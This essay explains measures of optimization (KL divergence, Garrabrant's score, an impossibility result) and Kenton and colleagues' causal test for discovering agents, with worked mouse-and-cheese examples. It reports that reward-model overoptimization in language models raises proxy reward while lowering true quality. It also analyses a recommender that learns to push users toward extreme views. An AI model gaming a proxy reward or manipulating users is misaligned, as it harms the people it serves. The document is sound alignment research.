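|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| 1 | 24 | 24.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 22 | 22.25 | 23 |
| 3 | 21 | 21.125 | 22 |
| 4 | 20.5 | 20.5625 | 21.5 |

The frozen thermostat still cools the room by 4 degrees, then 2, 1 and 0.5, as it did in the undisturbed room, but it doesn't respond to the extra degree. After four steps, the last column still shows that full degree, while the reacting thermostat has reduced it to 1/16 of a degree. The reacting thermostat therefore scores log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A rock in a pipe scores zero because it cannot react, so freezing it changes nothing. A miswired thermostat that increased every deviation by half at each step would score −2.3 bits after four steps.

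Bostock's first example had a much weaker thermostat, which removed about 1% of the deviation at each of 1,000 steps. Doubling its strength doubled the score, and adding large swings in the room's temperature left the score unchanged. A more realistic thermostat with limited power scores zero when the room is far from the set temperature, even though it is heating or cooling at full power. One degree more or less doesn't change what it does.

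To get a sensible total, Bostock added up the fraction of the disturbance removed across all starting temperatures between 5 and 45 degrees. After 10 units of time, a thermostat that can change the temperature by 1 degree per unit scored 19.96, and one with half the power scored 9.98. These scores are about as expected, since in that time the stronger thermostat could correct any room up to 10 degrees too warm or too cold, a range of 20 degrees.

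Bostock then tried the Lorenz system, three linked equations known for chaotic behaviour. With settings that make all three variables shrink to zero, one variable had a negative score for its effect on the others, so a system can settle down without its parts optimizing one another. With chaotic settings, the scores varied widely and were mostly negative. In one case the two differences had opposite signs, which made their ratio negative. Bostock's formula at that stage took the logarithm of the ratio directly, so it gave a complex number.

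The measure is local, meaning that it depends only on tiny changes around what actually happened. It therefore cannot distinguish a mouse that has learned where the cheese is from one hard-wired to go right. Let q be the probability that the cheese is on the right, normally 0.9. If q falls to 0.89, both mice still go right and both score zero. If q falls to 0.1, the learner switches sides and cancels the whole disturbance, but a derivative taken at 0.9 does not capture this.

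### What a good measure would have to satisfy

Neither a KL divergence nor a sensitivity depends on the optimizer's goal. A mouse that always goes left gets cheese only 30% of the time, but it scores the same 1, 0.19 and 0.12 bits against the coin-tosser as the mouse that always goes right. The count can also be large when nothing has become more concentrated. Shifting a bell curve sideways by ten standard deviations, without narrowing it, produces a divergence of 72 bits. One of Wentworth's readers doubted that such a shift should count as optimization and preferred to keep a uniform reference.

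*Towards Measures of Optimisation* found that adding a utility function to repair the measure does not yield a usable count of bits. Wentworth had shown elsewhere that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the number of bits needed to describe the outcome under a suitable code, but the number of extra bits then equals the number of extra units of utility. Going right beats going left by 0.4 bits if cheese is worth 1 and by 4 bits if cheese is worth 10, although the mouse's preferences and behaviour are the same in both cases.

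Matt MacDermott posted that review in May 2023 and published a sequel with a colleague in August. The sequel formally states six conditions that a measure of optimization should meet. The measure takes as inputs a default distribution p over outcomes, the distribution pₐ that results from an action, and a utility function u.

1. Small changes in the inputs produce small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
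3. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility where it was.
5. An action with higher expected utility always gets a higher score.
6. The score of a random mixture of two actions is the corresponding average of their scores.

The seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be interesting and not weird. In particular, it shouldn't just be expected utility under another name. But the sequel proves that only measures of that kind meet the first six requirements.

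The argument starts from the sixth condition. If scores average in this way, each single outcome must have a score of its own, and the score of an action is the average over the outcomes it might produce. Those outcome scores amount to a utility function. By the fifth condition, it must rank every action in the same order as the original u. A classic theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the two functions differ only in their scale and zero point, and the fourth condition fixes the zero at the default's expected utility. What remains is

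score = (expected utility after the action − expected utility by default) / scale,

where the scale may depend on p and u in complicated ways. With the coin-tosser as the default and a scale of 1, going right scores 0.20 and going left −0.20. There are no logarithms in this formula and nothing resembling a bit. The sequel treats the result as fairly strong evidence against the whole approach, though an unusual choice of scale might still turn out to be interesting.

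None of the proposals it examines meets all six conditions:

| Proposal | Conditions it fails |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's improbability of doing as well | 1, 4, 5 |
| The same, weighted by utility | 1, 4, 5 |
| Altair's relative gain in expected utility | 3 |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | 6 |

Yudkowsky's measure, for instance, can give a higher score to an action with lower expected utility. Suppose that three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. Alex Altair's 2012 proposal divides the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the default expected utility. The mouse then scores 0.4 for going right, but adding 1 to every utility lowers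 that score to 0.13.

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the sixth condition. His proposal uses KL divergence to measure disturbance without reference to a goal, and scores an action by the smallest disturbance of the default that would do at least as well as the action. When an action makes things worse, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would get back to the default level. Going right scores 0.13 bits and going left scores −0.12. The magnitudes differ slightly because the distributions enter the divergence in a different order.

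Effort that serves no purpose adds nothing to the score under this definition. If the mouse also twitches its left whisker every time, where the stand-in would choose a whisker at random, an ordinary KL count over cheese and whiskers rises from 0.12 to 1.12 bits. Garrabrant's score stays at 0.13 because the mouse could have done as well without the twitch. A drawback is that a mixture of two behaviors no longer scores the average of their separate scores. A mouse that goes right three quarters of the time is halfway between the coin-tosser and the hard-wired mouse, but it scores only 0.03.

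A commenter questioned the fifth condition instead. For someone who wants money, a menial job might pay more than robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, but it isn't clear that taking the job requires more optimization. The reply was that one might want to give credit only for useful optimization, however difficult the useless kind is. They disagree about whether to measure optimization by its difficulty or its benefit.

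### KL divergence in language models

All the numbers so far come from hand-written models, except the evolutionary ones, which come from population genetics. Bostock hoped to apply the sensitivity measure to neural networks but does not seem to have published a result, and there seems to be no published estimate of Garrabrant's score for any trained system. Developers of language models do routinely compute KL divergence from a reference, but only for the model's direct outputs.

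Researchers make this comparison in reinforcement learning, where a language model learns to write responses that earn a high reward. The reference is usually the same model before this training, so nobody has to invent a stand-in for the world without the optimizer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual method is to sample tokens (words or parts of words) from the trained model and compute their probabilities under the reference model. This is feasible because a language model assigns an explicit probability to every token it might write. Very few other systems provide such probabilities, and none are available for the text's effects on the world.

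Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explicitly treated this divergence as an amount of optimization. They used models from the GPT-3 series and two ways of optimizing. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. For best-of-n the divergence has a formula,

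KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

in nats, which are units of 1.44 bits. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0 nats, or 14.4 bits. These numbers depend only on n, so they would be the same for any model and any reward.

The reward model was an imperfect proxy for a larger "gold" model, which stood in for human judges. As the KL divergence grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of that divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. On this curve, the gain falls back to zero when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. More bits of optimization can therefore produce worse results on the real goal.

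Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without any gain, like the wasted whisker twitch. A tiny but well-aimed change, like the few lines of code, can also alter a model's behaviour a lot while adding very little KL.

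Some researchers use the divergence from the reference policy just to check that training is having an effect. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning runs on mathematics problems. In the successful run, the divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084. In the other, it reached only 0.003, and the model hardly changed.

Wentworth's theorem implies that such figures are upper bounds on the divergence in anything further away. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses cannot move the distribution of any effect on the reader more than 8.5 bits from what an unselected response would have produced. The actual divergence may be smaller, and Gao and colleagues did not measure it beyond the text.

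Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, used Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model, to choose an agent's next step. In one task it picked the next of 8 safety tests, and in the other it moved between 12 checkpoints in a physics problem. A parser sorted the model's responses by the state they led to. Because the parser discards everything else about the text, the divergence measured over states can be no larger than the divergence measured over responses. There were so few states that they could estimate every transition probability by resetting the model to each state and sampling 4,096 times. They did this before training and again after each of eight training rounds.

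They compared the results with the ideal outcome of training that balances reward against divergence from the original model. If Qᵢⱼ is the original probability of going from state i to state j, and Rᵢⱼ is the reward for doing so, the ideal probability is

Tᵢⱼ = Qᵢⱼ exp(Rᵢⱼ/β) / Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and a smaller β means stronger pressure towards reward. This is the distribution that departs least from the original for the reward it earns, which is close to Garrabrant's idea with the order of the KL divergence reversed. The predicted changes in the transition probabilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics problem. The best-fitting β was three to three and a half times its nominal value, so the real training had pushed the model less hard than the ideal version would have.

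These measurements are enough to count the bits of optimization in each choice. Song and Zhu used a symmetric version of KL divergence to compare one round with another, but their main results are about reward, entropy and the pattern of transitions. Their analysis also stops at the model's choice of what to do next. For the mouse, that would be the decision to go right, before it has taken a step on the ice.

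## Finding agents by changing how the world responds to them

Counting bits cannot distinguish the hard-wired mouse from the learner, because the count depends only on what each mouse does. Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm, for example, would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The idea builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of agents as systems whose behaviour is moved by reasons.

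In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed an earlier formal definition based on compression, in which a system is an agent if supposing it has a goal gives a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues see two problems with this. A single choice between left and right already has such a short description that supposing a goal can't shorten it much. The definition also depends only on what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to fit a pipe could pass as an agent. A definition based on adaptation avoids both problems because it includes a mouse that can change its mind about a single binary choice and excludes a rock, which can't adapt.

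### A variable for every rule

To turn the definition into a test, Kenton and colleagues need variables that stand for policies and for the ways actions influence the world. They start from a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each variable from the variables pointing into it and some randomness of its own. They then divide the variables into two equal groups. Object-level variables, such as D, X and U, record what happens in one run. Each of them has exactly one mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which sets the rule that produces it. The mouse on ice has three:

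- D̃ is the mouse's policy.
- X̃ is p, the probability that the mouse's position matches its choice, normally 0.75.
- Ũ is q, the probability that the cheese is on the right, normally 0.9.

The result is a mechanised causal graph, which has three kinds of arrow. Object-level arrows form the chain D → X → U. Functional arrows run from each mechanism to the variable it controls, as in X̃ → X. Mechanism arrows run from one mechanism to another and represent a system's ability to adapt. Unlike object-level arrows, mechanism arrows can form loops, because two players can each adapt to the other's strategy.

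For the learner, there is a mechanism arrow from Ũ to D̃. It seems to run backwards in time, because the rule for the cheese affects the rule for the choice, even though the mouse chooses before it finds the cheese. Kenton and colleagues explain such arrows with two rounds of a simple learning problem. Applied to the mouse, yesterday's q affected whether it found cheese yesterday, and that result affects its policy today. Leaving yesterday's events out of the diagram gives an arrow directly from yesterday's q to today's policy, and merging the two days' variables then gives Ũ → D̃. When a reader of their forum post asked how to tell which variables of a real system are mechanisms, Kenton and colleagues pointed to this derivation.

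### Three earlier ideas

The statistician Philip Dawid was already drawing nodes for rules and interventions in 2002. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, explains why ordinary arrows are not enough. The chains D → X → U and D ← X ← U both imply only that, once we know the mouse's position, its choice gives no further information about the cheese. We therefore can't tell which chain is right just by watching the mouse. Dawid's remedy is to add a node that records whether someone has set D from outside, with an "idle" value for when nobody has. The first chain then allows the position to respond when someone sets the choice, and the second does not. Dawid's 2002 paper also gave each variable a parameter node for its probabilities. According to Kenton and colleagues, it acknowledged that these nodes could be linked but did not study the links.

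Game theorists had meanwhile studied links between rules. In Koller and Milch's *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001), Alice considers poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree because it blocks her ocean view. Bob can't see the poisoning, but he can see whether the tree is sick and can call a tree doctor. To work out whether poisoning the tree is worthwhile, Alice needs to know Bob's rule for calling the doctor. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule, because once he has seen the tree's condition, her rule gives him no further information about whether it will survive. Koller and Milch therefore call Bob's decision strategically relevant to Alice's.

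Koller and Milch also showed how to check for strategic relevance from the graph alone. They add an imaginary parent to Bob's decision, representing his rule, and check whether any open path leads from this parent to what Alice cares about, given her choice and what she can observe. If no such path exists, Bob's rule never matters to her best choice, but if one does, his rule matters in at least some game with that graph. They used this test to break large games into smaller ones that are easier to solve.

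In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues combined the two ideas in mechanised games, which have one variable for each player's decision rule and one for every other rule in the game. They distinguish interventions made before the players choose their policies from those made afterwards. In their example, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy can go to university before applying for a job. The firm's automated hiring system sees the worker's education but not their temperament. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if they are lazy.

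Suppose someone makes university compulsory after the hiring system has settled on its rule. The worker's expected payoff could then be as high as 3.5 or as low as −1.5. The low figure arises if no worker used to go to university and the system's rule happens to reject all graduates. If the firm knows about the change in advance, its best rule is to hire everyone, because it gains more from a good hire than it loses from a bad one. The worker's expected payoff is then 3.5. The first case corresponds to an intervention on an object-level variable, and the second to an intervention on a mechanism.

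In a mechanised game, the modeller must first specify which variables are decisions and who makes them. Kenton and colleagues remove these labels and try to recover them from experiments.

### Caring about cheese but not about ice

The learner adapts both when the cheese moves and when the ice changes, but it cares about the ice only because slipping affects its chance of cheese. To tell a goal from a means, Kenton and colleagues cut the connection between them. They call this a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's rule so that the variable ignores its object-level parents:

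Pr(V | parents of V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = Pr(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ)).

For example, an experimenter could carry the mouse to the right square whichever way it tried to go. If the experimenter does this in every run, the mouse can learn that its choice no longer matters.

A mechanism arrow W̃ → Ṽ is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions.

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects any of its children, under at least one intervention that cuts them off. The system must care about W for its own sake.
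2. Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V no longer affects any of its children, under every intervention that cuts them off. The response must depend on what V can bring about.

*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a less formal account, describes a terminal edge roughly as one that would remain even if W had no outgoing arrows. This description covers only the first condition. The second excludes a rule that responds to W's rule regardless of what V can bring about. For example, a toy mouse could be wired to a cheese dispenser so that changing the dispenser's setting always reverses the toy's direction.

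### Algorithm 1: drawing and labelling the arrows

The first algorithm takes the results of all possible interventions and returns a mechanised causal graph with its terminal edges marked. It begins with leave-one-out causal discovery.

1. Start with no arrows.
2. Choose two variables, W and V, and hold every other variable fixed by intervention.
3. Switch W from one value to another. If the distribution of V changes, draw an arrow from W to V. If it doesn't, try other values of W and other settings of the fixed variables.
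4. Repeat this for every ordered pair of variables.

The mouse example has six variables, which form 30 ordered pairs. The procedure recovers the chain D → X → U and draws an arrow from each mechanism to the variable it controls.

The learner's policy responds to both of the other mechanisms. Going right beats going left by

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

in the chance of cheese, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 with the normal settings. Moving the cheese so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1 makes this −0.40, and the learner switches to going left. Making the ice so treacherous that p falls from 0.75 to 0.25 has the same effect. The algorithm therefore draws Ũ → D̃ and X̃ → D̃. It draws no arrows in the opposite direction, since forcing a new policy on the mouse moves neither the cheese nor the ice. Seven of the 30 pairs end up with an arrow.

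The learner switches direction only if q changes enough. Lowering q to 0.6 would not be enough, because going right would still be better. Leave-one-out discovery detects the switch because, unlike Bostock's sensitivity measure, it tries every value.

The algorithm then sorts the arrows into the three kinds. It stops with an error if an arrow fits none of them, such as one from an object-level variable to a mechanism, or if an object-level variable does not have exactly one mechanism. The remaining steps label the terminal edges.

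5. For each mechanism arrow W̃ → Ṽ, cut W off from its children and change W̃. If Ṽ still responds in at least one such experiment, label the arrow terminal.
6. Cut V off from its children and change W̃ again. If Ṽ responds in any such experiment, remove the label.

The table gives the experiments that matter for the learner, assuming that it goes right whenever the two choices are equally good.

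| Rules in force | Chance of cheese after going right | Chance of cheese after going left | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 0.30 | Goes right |
| Cheese moved | 0.30 | 0.70 | Goes left |
| Ice reversed | 0.30 | 0.70 | Goes left |
| Cheese half the time in either square, normal ice | 0.50 | 0.50 | Goes right |
| Cheese half the time in either square, ice reversed | 0.50 | 0.50 | Goes right |
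| Mouse always ends up on the right, normal cheese | 0.90 | 0.90 | Goes right |
| Mouse always ends up on the right, cheese moved | 0.10 | 0.10 | Goes right |

For Ũ → D̃, there is nothing to cut in step 5 because U has no children. The learner responds when the cheese moves, so the arrow gets the label. Step 6 uses the last two rows, in which the mouse's choice no longer affects its position. Moving the cheese then changes how often the mouse eats but not how it behaves, so the label stays.

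For X̃ → D̃, the arrow from the slip rate, step 5 cuts the position off from the cheese, as in the fourth and fifth rows. Reversing the ice then makes no difference to the learner, because its position matters to the learner only as a way of getting cheese. The arrow therefore gets no label.

In reply to a question about running time, Kenton and colleagues roughly estimated that it grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But to conclude that an arrow is absent, the procedure has to try every setting of the other variables, and the number of settings grows exponentially. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each pair has 2 to the power 18, or 262,144, settings of the rest. Mechanisms usually have many more than two possible values. Leave-one-out discovery works even when the mechanisms form loops. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist under further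 assumptions.

### Algorithm 2: from arrows to agents

The second algorithm needs no new experiments. For each terminal edge from W̃ to Ṽ, it labels V a decision and W a utility. It labels all remaining variables as chance variables. It then groups the decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect, directly or through other decisions and utilities, and treats each group as one agent. The output is a game graph, which game theorists normally draw by hand.

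The learner has one terminal edge, Ũ → D̃, so the algorithm classifies D as a decision, U as a utility and X as a chance variable. It finds one agent, which chooses a direction in order to affect whether it gets cheese.

The hard-wired mouse goes right under every set of rules. Its policy doesn't respond to the cheese or the ice, so its graph has no mechanism arrows and the algorithm finds no agent. The same is true of the coin-tosser, whose chance of going right is always 0.5. Counting bits groups the hard-wired mouse with the learner, but this test groups it with the coin-tosser. A mouse that learned to go right and then lost the ability to learn would also fail the test, although the learning process that produced its habit would pass. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats and trained AI systems the same way.

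The graph does not show which value of the utility variable an agent prefers. A mouse that had learned to avoid cheese would go left under the normal rules and switch to the right when the cheese moved, so its graph would be identical to that of a mouse that had learned to seek cheese.

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If U were missing from the learner's model, the position would have no children left to cut, and X̃ → D̃ would count as terminal. The algorithm would identify the position as something the mouse cares about. If D were missing instead, the rule for the position would include the mouse's policy, and X would become the decision. Kenton and colleagues accept this. They call a choice of variables a frame, and describe something as a decision or a utility relative to that frame.

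### Five assumptions and a theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct game graph if five assumptions hold.

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, all its decisions and utilities are connected, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent responds with the best possible policy, including in situations that rarely arise.
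3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good policies without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

The proof identifies each decision by constructing an extreme experiment. For the mouse, the experimenter removes the ice, so that the mouse's position always matches its choice, and puts the cheese on the right every time. A mouse that responds perfectly goes right, then switches to the left when the experimenter puts the cheese there every time instead. In a longer chain, the experimenter makes each variable copy the one before it, so that the decision alone determines the utility. Reversing the last link makes the agent change its policy, which reveals a terminal edge. The fifth assumption makes this experiment possible, and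 the second guarantees that the agent changes its policy.

The proof also has to show that nothing else gets a terminal edge. A variable that is not a utility cannot affect an agent's payoff once the experimenter has cut it off from its children, so an agent that responds perfectly and breaks ties consistently will ignore changes to that variable's rule. For variables that are not decisions, the proof relies on the fourth assumption, that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. The theorem therefore does not establish that anything which adapts in this way is an agent.

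Kenton and colleagues expect the first assumption, in particular, to rule out interesting cases. If a human and a robot share one utility, the algorithm attributes all their decisions to a single agent. If an agent's payoff depends only on someone else's choice, the algorithm misses that agent and labels its decision and utility as chance.

Much weaker conditions are enough to find a decision. The model must include the agent's utility, or a variable on the path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape what the agent does. The experimenter must also be able to change the best policy in a way the agent can respond to. The method then finds the decision, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions. The abstract of the journal version, which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) republished as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds that the algorithm works "given a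 set of variables and under certain assumptions", a qualification missing from the original abstract.

### The two most demanding assumptions

Perfect response is a strict requirement because it includes switching direction for very small gains. Going right is better by one percentage point when q is 0.51 and worse by one when q is 0.49. A perfect learner switches between these cases, but a real mouse would need a great many runs to notice the difference. An experimenter who only wants to find an arrow can avoid this problem by making large changes, as in the table.

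Large changes do not help with step 6, which requires the mouse not to respond at all once its choice no longer matters. Suppose a hungry mouse explores more than a well-fed one. In the last two rows of the table, the mouse would always go right when cheese was plentiful and try both directions when cheese was scarce, even though neither direction was better. The algorithm would count this as a response, remove the label from Ũ → D̃, and wrongly classify a cheese-seeking mouse as not an agent. The second and third assumptions exclude such behaviour, but real animals and learning programs may well show it.

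The fifth assumption is that the experimenter has the power to make these changes. In a simulated world, a programmer can reverse the ice or disconnect the cheese by editing a few lines of code. To test the firm that sets a price, an experimenter would have to make sales rise when the price rises, and then make profit independent of sales. The firm would also have to know about each change, because the test measures adaptation and the firm can't adapt to a change it doesn't know about. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to inform because an experimenter can tell them, although they would also have to believe it.

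### Translating back from a game graph

Algorithm 3 goes in the opposite direction, converting a game graph into a mechanised causal graph. It adds a mechanism for every variable and uses a version of Koller and Milch's path test to decide which mechanisms each decision rule should respond to. An arrow is terminal if it comes from one of the agent's own utilities and the decision can affect that utility without going through another of them. Applied to the learner's game graph, the algorithm restores both mechanism arrows and marks only the one from the cheese as terminal. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under the five assumptions, applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 returns the original game graph. Applying Algorithm 2 and then Algorithm 3 returns the original mechanised graph only for graphs that come from such a game and in which every mechanism with an incoming arrow has an incoming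 terminal arrow. Other mechanised graphs contain dependencies that a game graph cannot represent.

### A limit on independent mechanisms

Mechanism arrows conflict with the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which researchers in causal machine learning often rely on. Under this principle, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. In a standard example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere.

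The learner violates both parts. It violates the first because moving the cheese changes its policy. It violates the second because someone who knows only that the learner has settled on going right can infer that (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is not negative. Unless the two choices are equally good, either the ice usually lets the mouse go where it wants and the cheese is usually on the right, or the ice usually sends the mouse the other way and the cheese is usually on the left. The hard-wired mouse's policy doesn't allow this inference.

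Hammond and colleagues also note that games break the principle. Kenton and colleagues specify that it fails for an agent's decision rule and for any mechanism that is strategically relevant to one. They expect violations in sociological data and in data that reinforcement learners generate during training. Methods that use the principle to infer causes from data could therefore go wrong when the data come from people or programs that adapt. Kenton and colleagues hope that Algorithm 1 can identify the mechanisms that depend on one another, so that researchers can keep using the principle for the rest.

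## What the agent-discovery test says about particular systems, and whether it has been run

Kenton and colleagues work through several systems on paper besides the mouse. They use two of them to correct earlier analyses of AI systems, and the test gives the wrong answer for two others.

### A recommender trained on a model of its users

A recommendation system can earn more clicks by nudging people towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. As a safeguard, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in *Agent Incentives* (2021) rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for the user's actual clicks.

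Everitt and colleagues use a graph with five variables. H₁ is the user's initial opinion, M is a model of that opinion, D is the recommendation, H₂ is the user's opinion after seeing it, and U is the predicted number of clicks. The system observes M before choosing D. The recommendation affects both H₂ and U, but no arrow runs from H₂ to U. Since changing the user's opinion can't raise the predicted clicks, they conclude that the system has no incentive to do it.

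Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, reach a different conclusion by asking where the prediction rule comes from. Engineers often fit it to past data. Suppose 20% of users click on calm articles. Provocative articles get clicks from 15% of users whose opinions haven't changed and 40% of users whom such articles have already made more extreme. If half the users in the data have become more extreme, the fitted rule predicts a 27.5% click rate for provocative articles, so the system recommends them. If opinions never shifted, the prediction would be 15% and the system would recommend calm articles.

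How people react to recommendations therefore affects the prediction rule, which affects the policy. In the mechanised graph, this adds the arrow H̃₂ → Ũ and completes the path H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃. Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as goal-directed influence, because the system adapts to how its recommendations change people.

The game graph can't show any of this. U has no children, so Ũ responds to H̃₂ whatever the experimenter cuts. The new arrow therefore never counts as terminal, and Algorithm 2 discards it. If the engineers had derived the predictions another way, as Everitt and colleagues probably intended, the arrow would be absent but the game graph would be the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis based on such graphs is reliable only when no mechanism except a decision's has incoming arrows.

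### One agent or two in actor-critic training

An actor-critic system is a reinforcement learner in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor learns to choose the action with the highest estimate. If the mouse on ice worked this way, its critic's reward estimates would settle at 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left, and its actor would go right.

Reversing the ice would swap the critic's estimates, and the actor would then go left. But if an experimenter held the critic's estimates fixed, reversing the ice would have no effect on the actor. Algorithm 1 therefore draws an arrow from the rule for the ice to the critic's rule but not to the actor's. It identifies two agents, neither of which has the actual reward, R, as its utility. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is −(R − Y)².

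The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that a seemingly reasonable diagram of this system treats only the critic as an agent and puts neither the state nor the reward on a path from the critic's decision to its utility. The usual analysis would then imply that the system isn't trying to influence either of them, although the system as a whole plainly is. The test reveals the mistake by identifying the actor as a second agent, but it doesn't give the right conclusion about incentives, because the existing analysis handles only one agent at a time.

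Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser graph that leaves out the critic and contains only the action, the state and the reward. It has one agent, which pursues the reward and has an incentive to influence the state. They call this graph accurate too, but do not prove it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove that it is in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They require that changing a mechanism in the detailed model and then summarizing the outcome give the same distribution as making the corresponding change in the coarse model, and they show that the one-agent graph meets this condition.

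Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups of mechanisms cannot form an agent. If no mechanism in a group responds to any other mechanism, the group as a whole can't adapt either, provided that the coarse model keeps every detail of what the group observes.

### Systems that adapt only through their makers

Most reinforcement learners stop learning before deployment. If the effects of their actions later change, they keep following the same policy until someone retrains them. Like the thermostat, such a fixed policy generally counts as an agent only together with the process that produced it, in this case training.

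In the comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Everitt applied the same reasoning to biology. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so Everitt attributed it to a decision by evolution. Everitt said the same of an ant fighting to defend its queen. Everitt wanted a separate category of "proper agents", which can adapt without help from whatever made them. Humans would qualify, but an ant probably wouldn't quite.

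Including the maker makes the definition very broad. A rock that a plumber cut to fit a pipe counts as part of an agent, because the plumber would have cut it differently for a wider pipe, but an identical rock that fell in does not.

Adapting without a maker's help is much harder. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that an agent that kept succeeding when the mechanisms around it changed would need a model of which mechanism does what. It cites a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt, which covers almost all decision problems that meet certain conditions. If an agent responds nearly optimally to every local change in such a problem, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility. The model's error falls to zero as the responses approach perfection. Therefore, only a system that has an accurate causal model, or one that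 gets the chance to relearn after each change, can give the perfect responses that Kenton and colleagues assume.

The test also covers agents whose choices a human can override. In the graph, the choice after any override comes between the agent's decision and its consequences, as the mouse's position on the ice does. An agent usually does better if it takes the override rule into account, so an arrow runs from that rule to the agent's policy.

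### Two cases the test gets wrong

In an assistance game, a human knows what they want and a robot has to infer it from the human's actions. Each makes two decisions, and all four affect a utility that they share. Kenton and colleagues believe that Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised graph for this game, and so the error comes from Algorithm 2, which merges the human and the robot into one agent.

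Kenton and colleagues suggest checking for sufficient recall, which requires that one agent's rules not depend on one another in a loop. The human's best rule depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's best rule depends on how the human behaves. Such a loop could be a sign that the group contains two agents, but Kenton and colleagues leave the idea to future work.

The other failure involves an agent that benefits only from someone else's decision. Suppose a manager sets a salesperson's bonus, a head office pays it, and the manager's success depends only on how hard the salesperson works. The salesperson doesn't see this month's bonus in advance but has learned how large a bonus the manager usually sets. Changing the bonus in a single month doesn't affect the manager's success, because the salesperson has already done the work, but a manager who is generous every month gets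 more effort.

The manager's rule therefore affects the manager's utility by changing the salesperson's rule. The test's assumptions rule out this kind of strategizing, so Algorithm 2 labels both the bonus and the manager's success as chance variables. Many threats, promises and reputations work like the manager's bonus. Kenton and colleagues leave open which learning systems would discover such strategies.

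### Choices that the modeller makes by hand

Leaving out a variable can change the test's result, as it did for the mouse. Kenton and colleagues give another example involving the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it and the correctness of its readings.

| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
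| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

They argue that these answers are consistent. In the first row, the thermometer's mechanism is how a thermometer is built from its blueprint. The second row omits the blueprint, so the mechanism is the rule for which thermometer gets built, and that rule includes the designer's choice. All three descriptions are reasonable, but only someone who already knows roughly what the system is for can choose between them.

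MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The modeller must say which variables are mechanisms, but the test does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, a mouse sees whether cheese is on the left or the right, then moves. The modeller can treat the cheese's location as an ordinary variable or as part of the rule that determines whether a move leads to cheese. The causal structure is the same in both versions, but the test finds an agent only in the second.

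Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, made a similar objection in the comments on the forum post. Carey doubted that there are objectively right answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and thought the definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt replied that repeating the situation naturally separates ordinary variables, which take new values in each run, from mechanisms, which stay the same.

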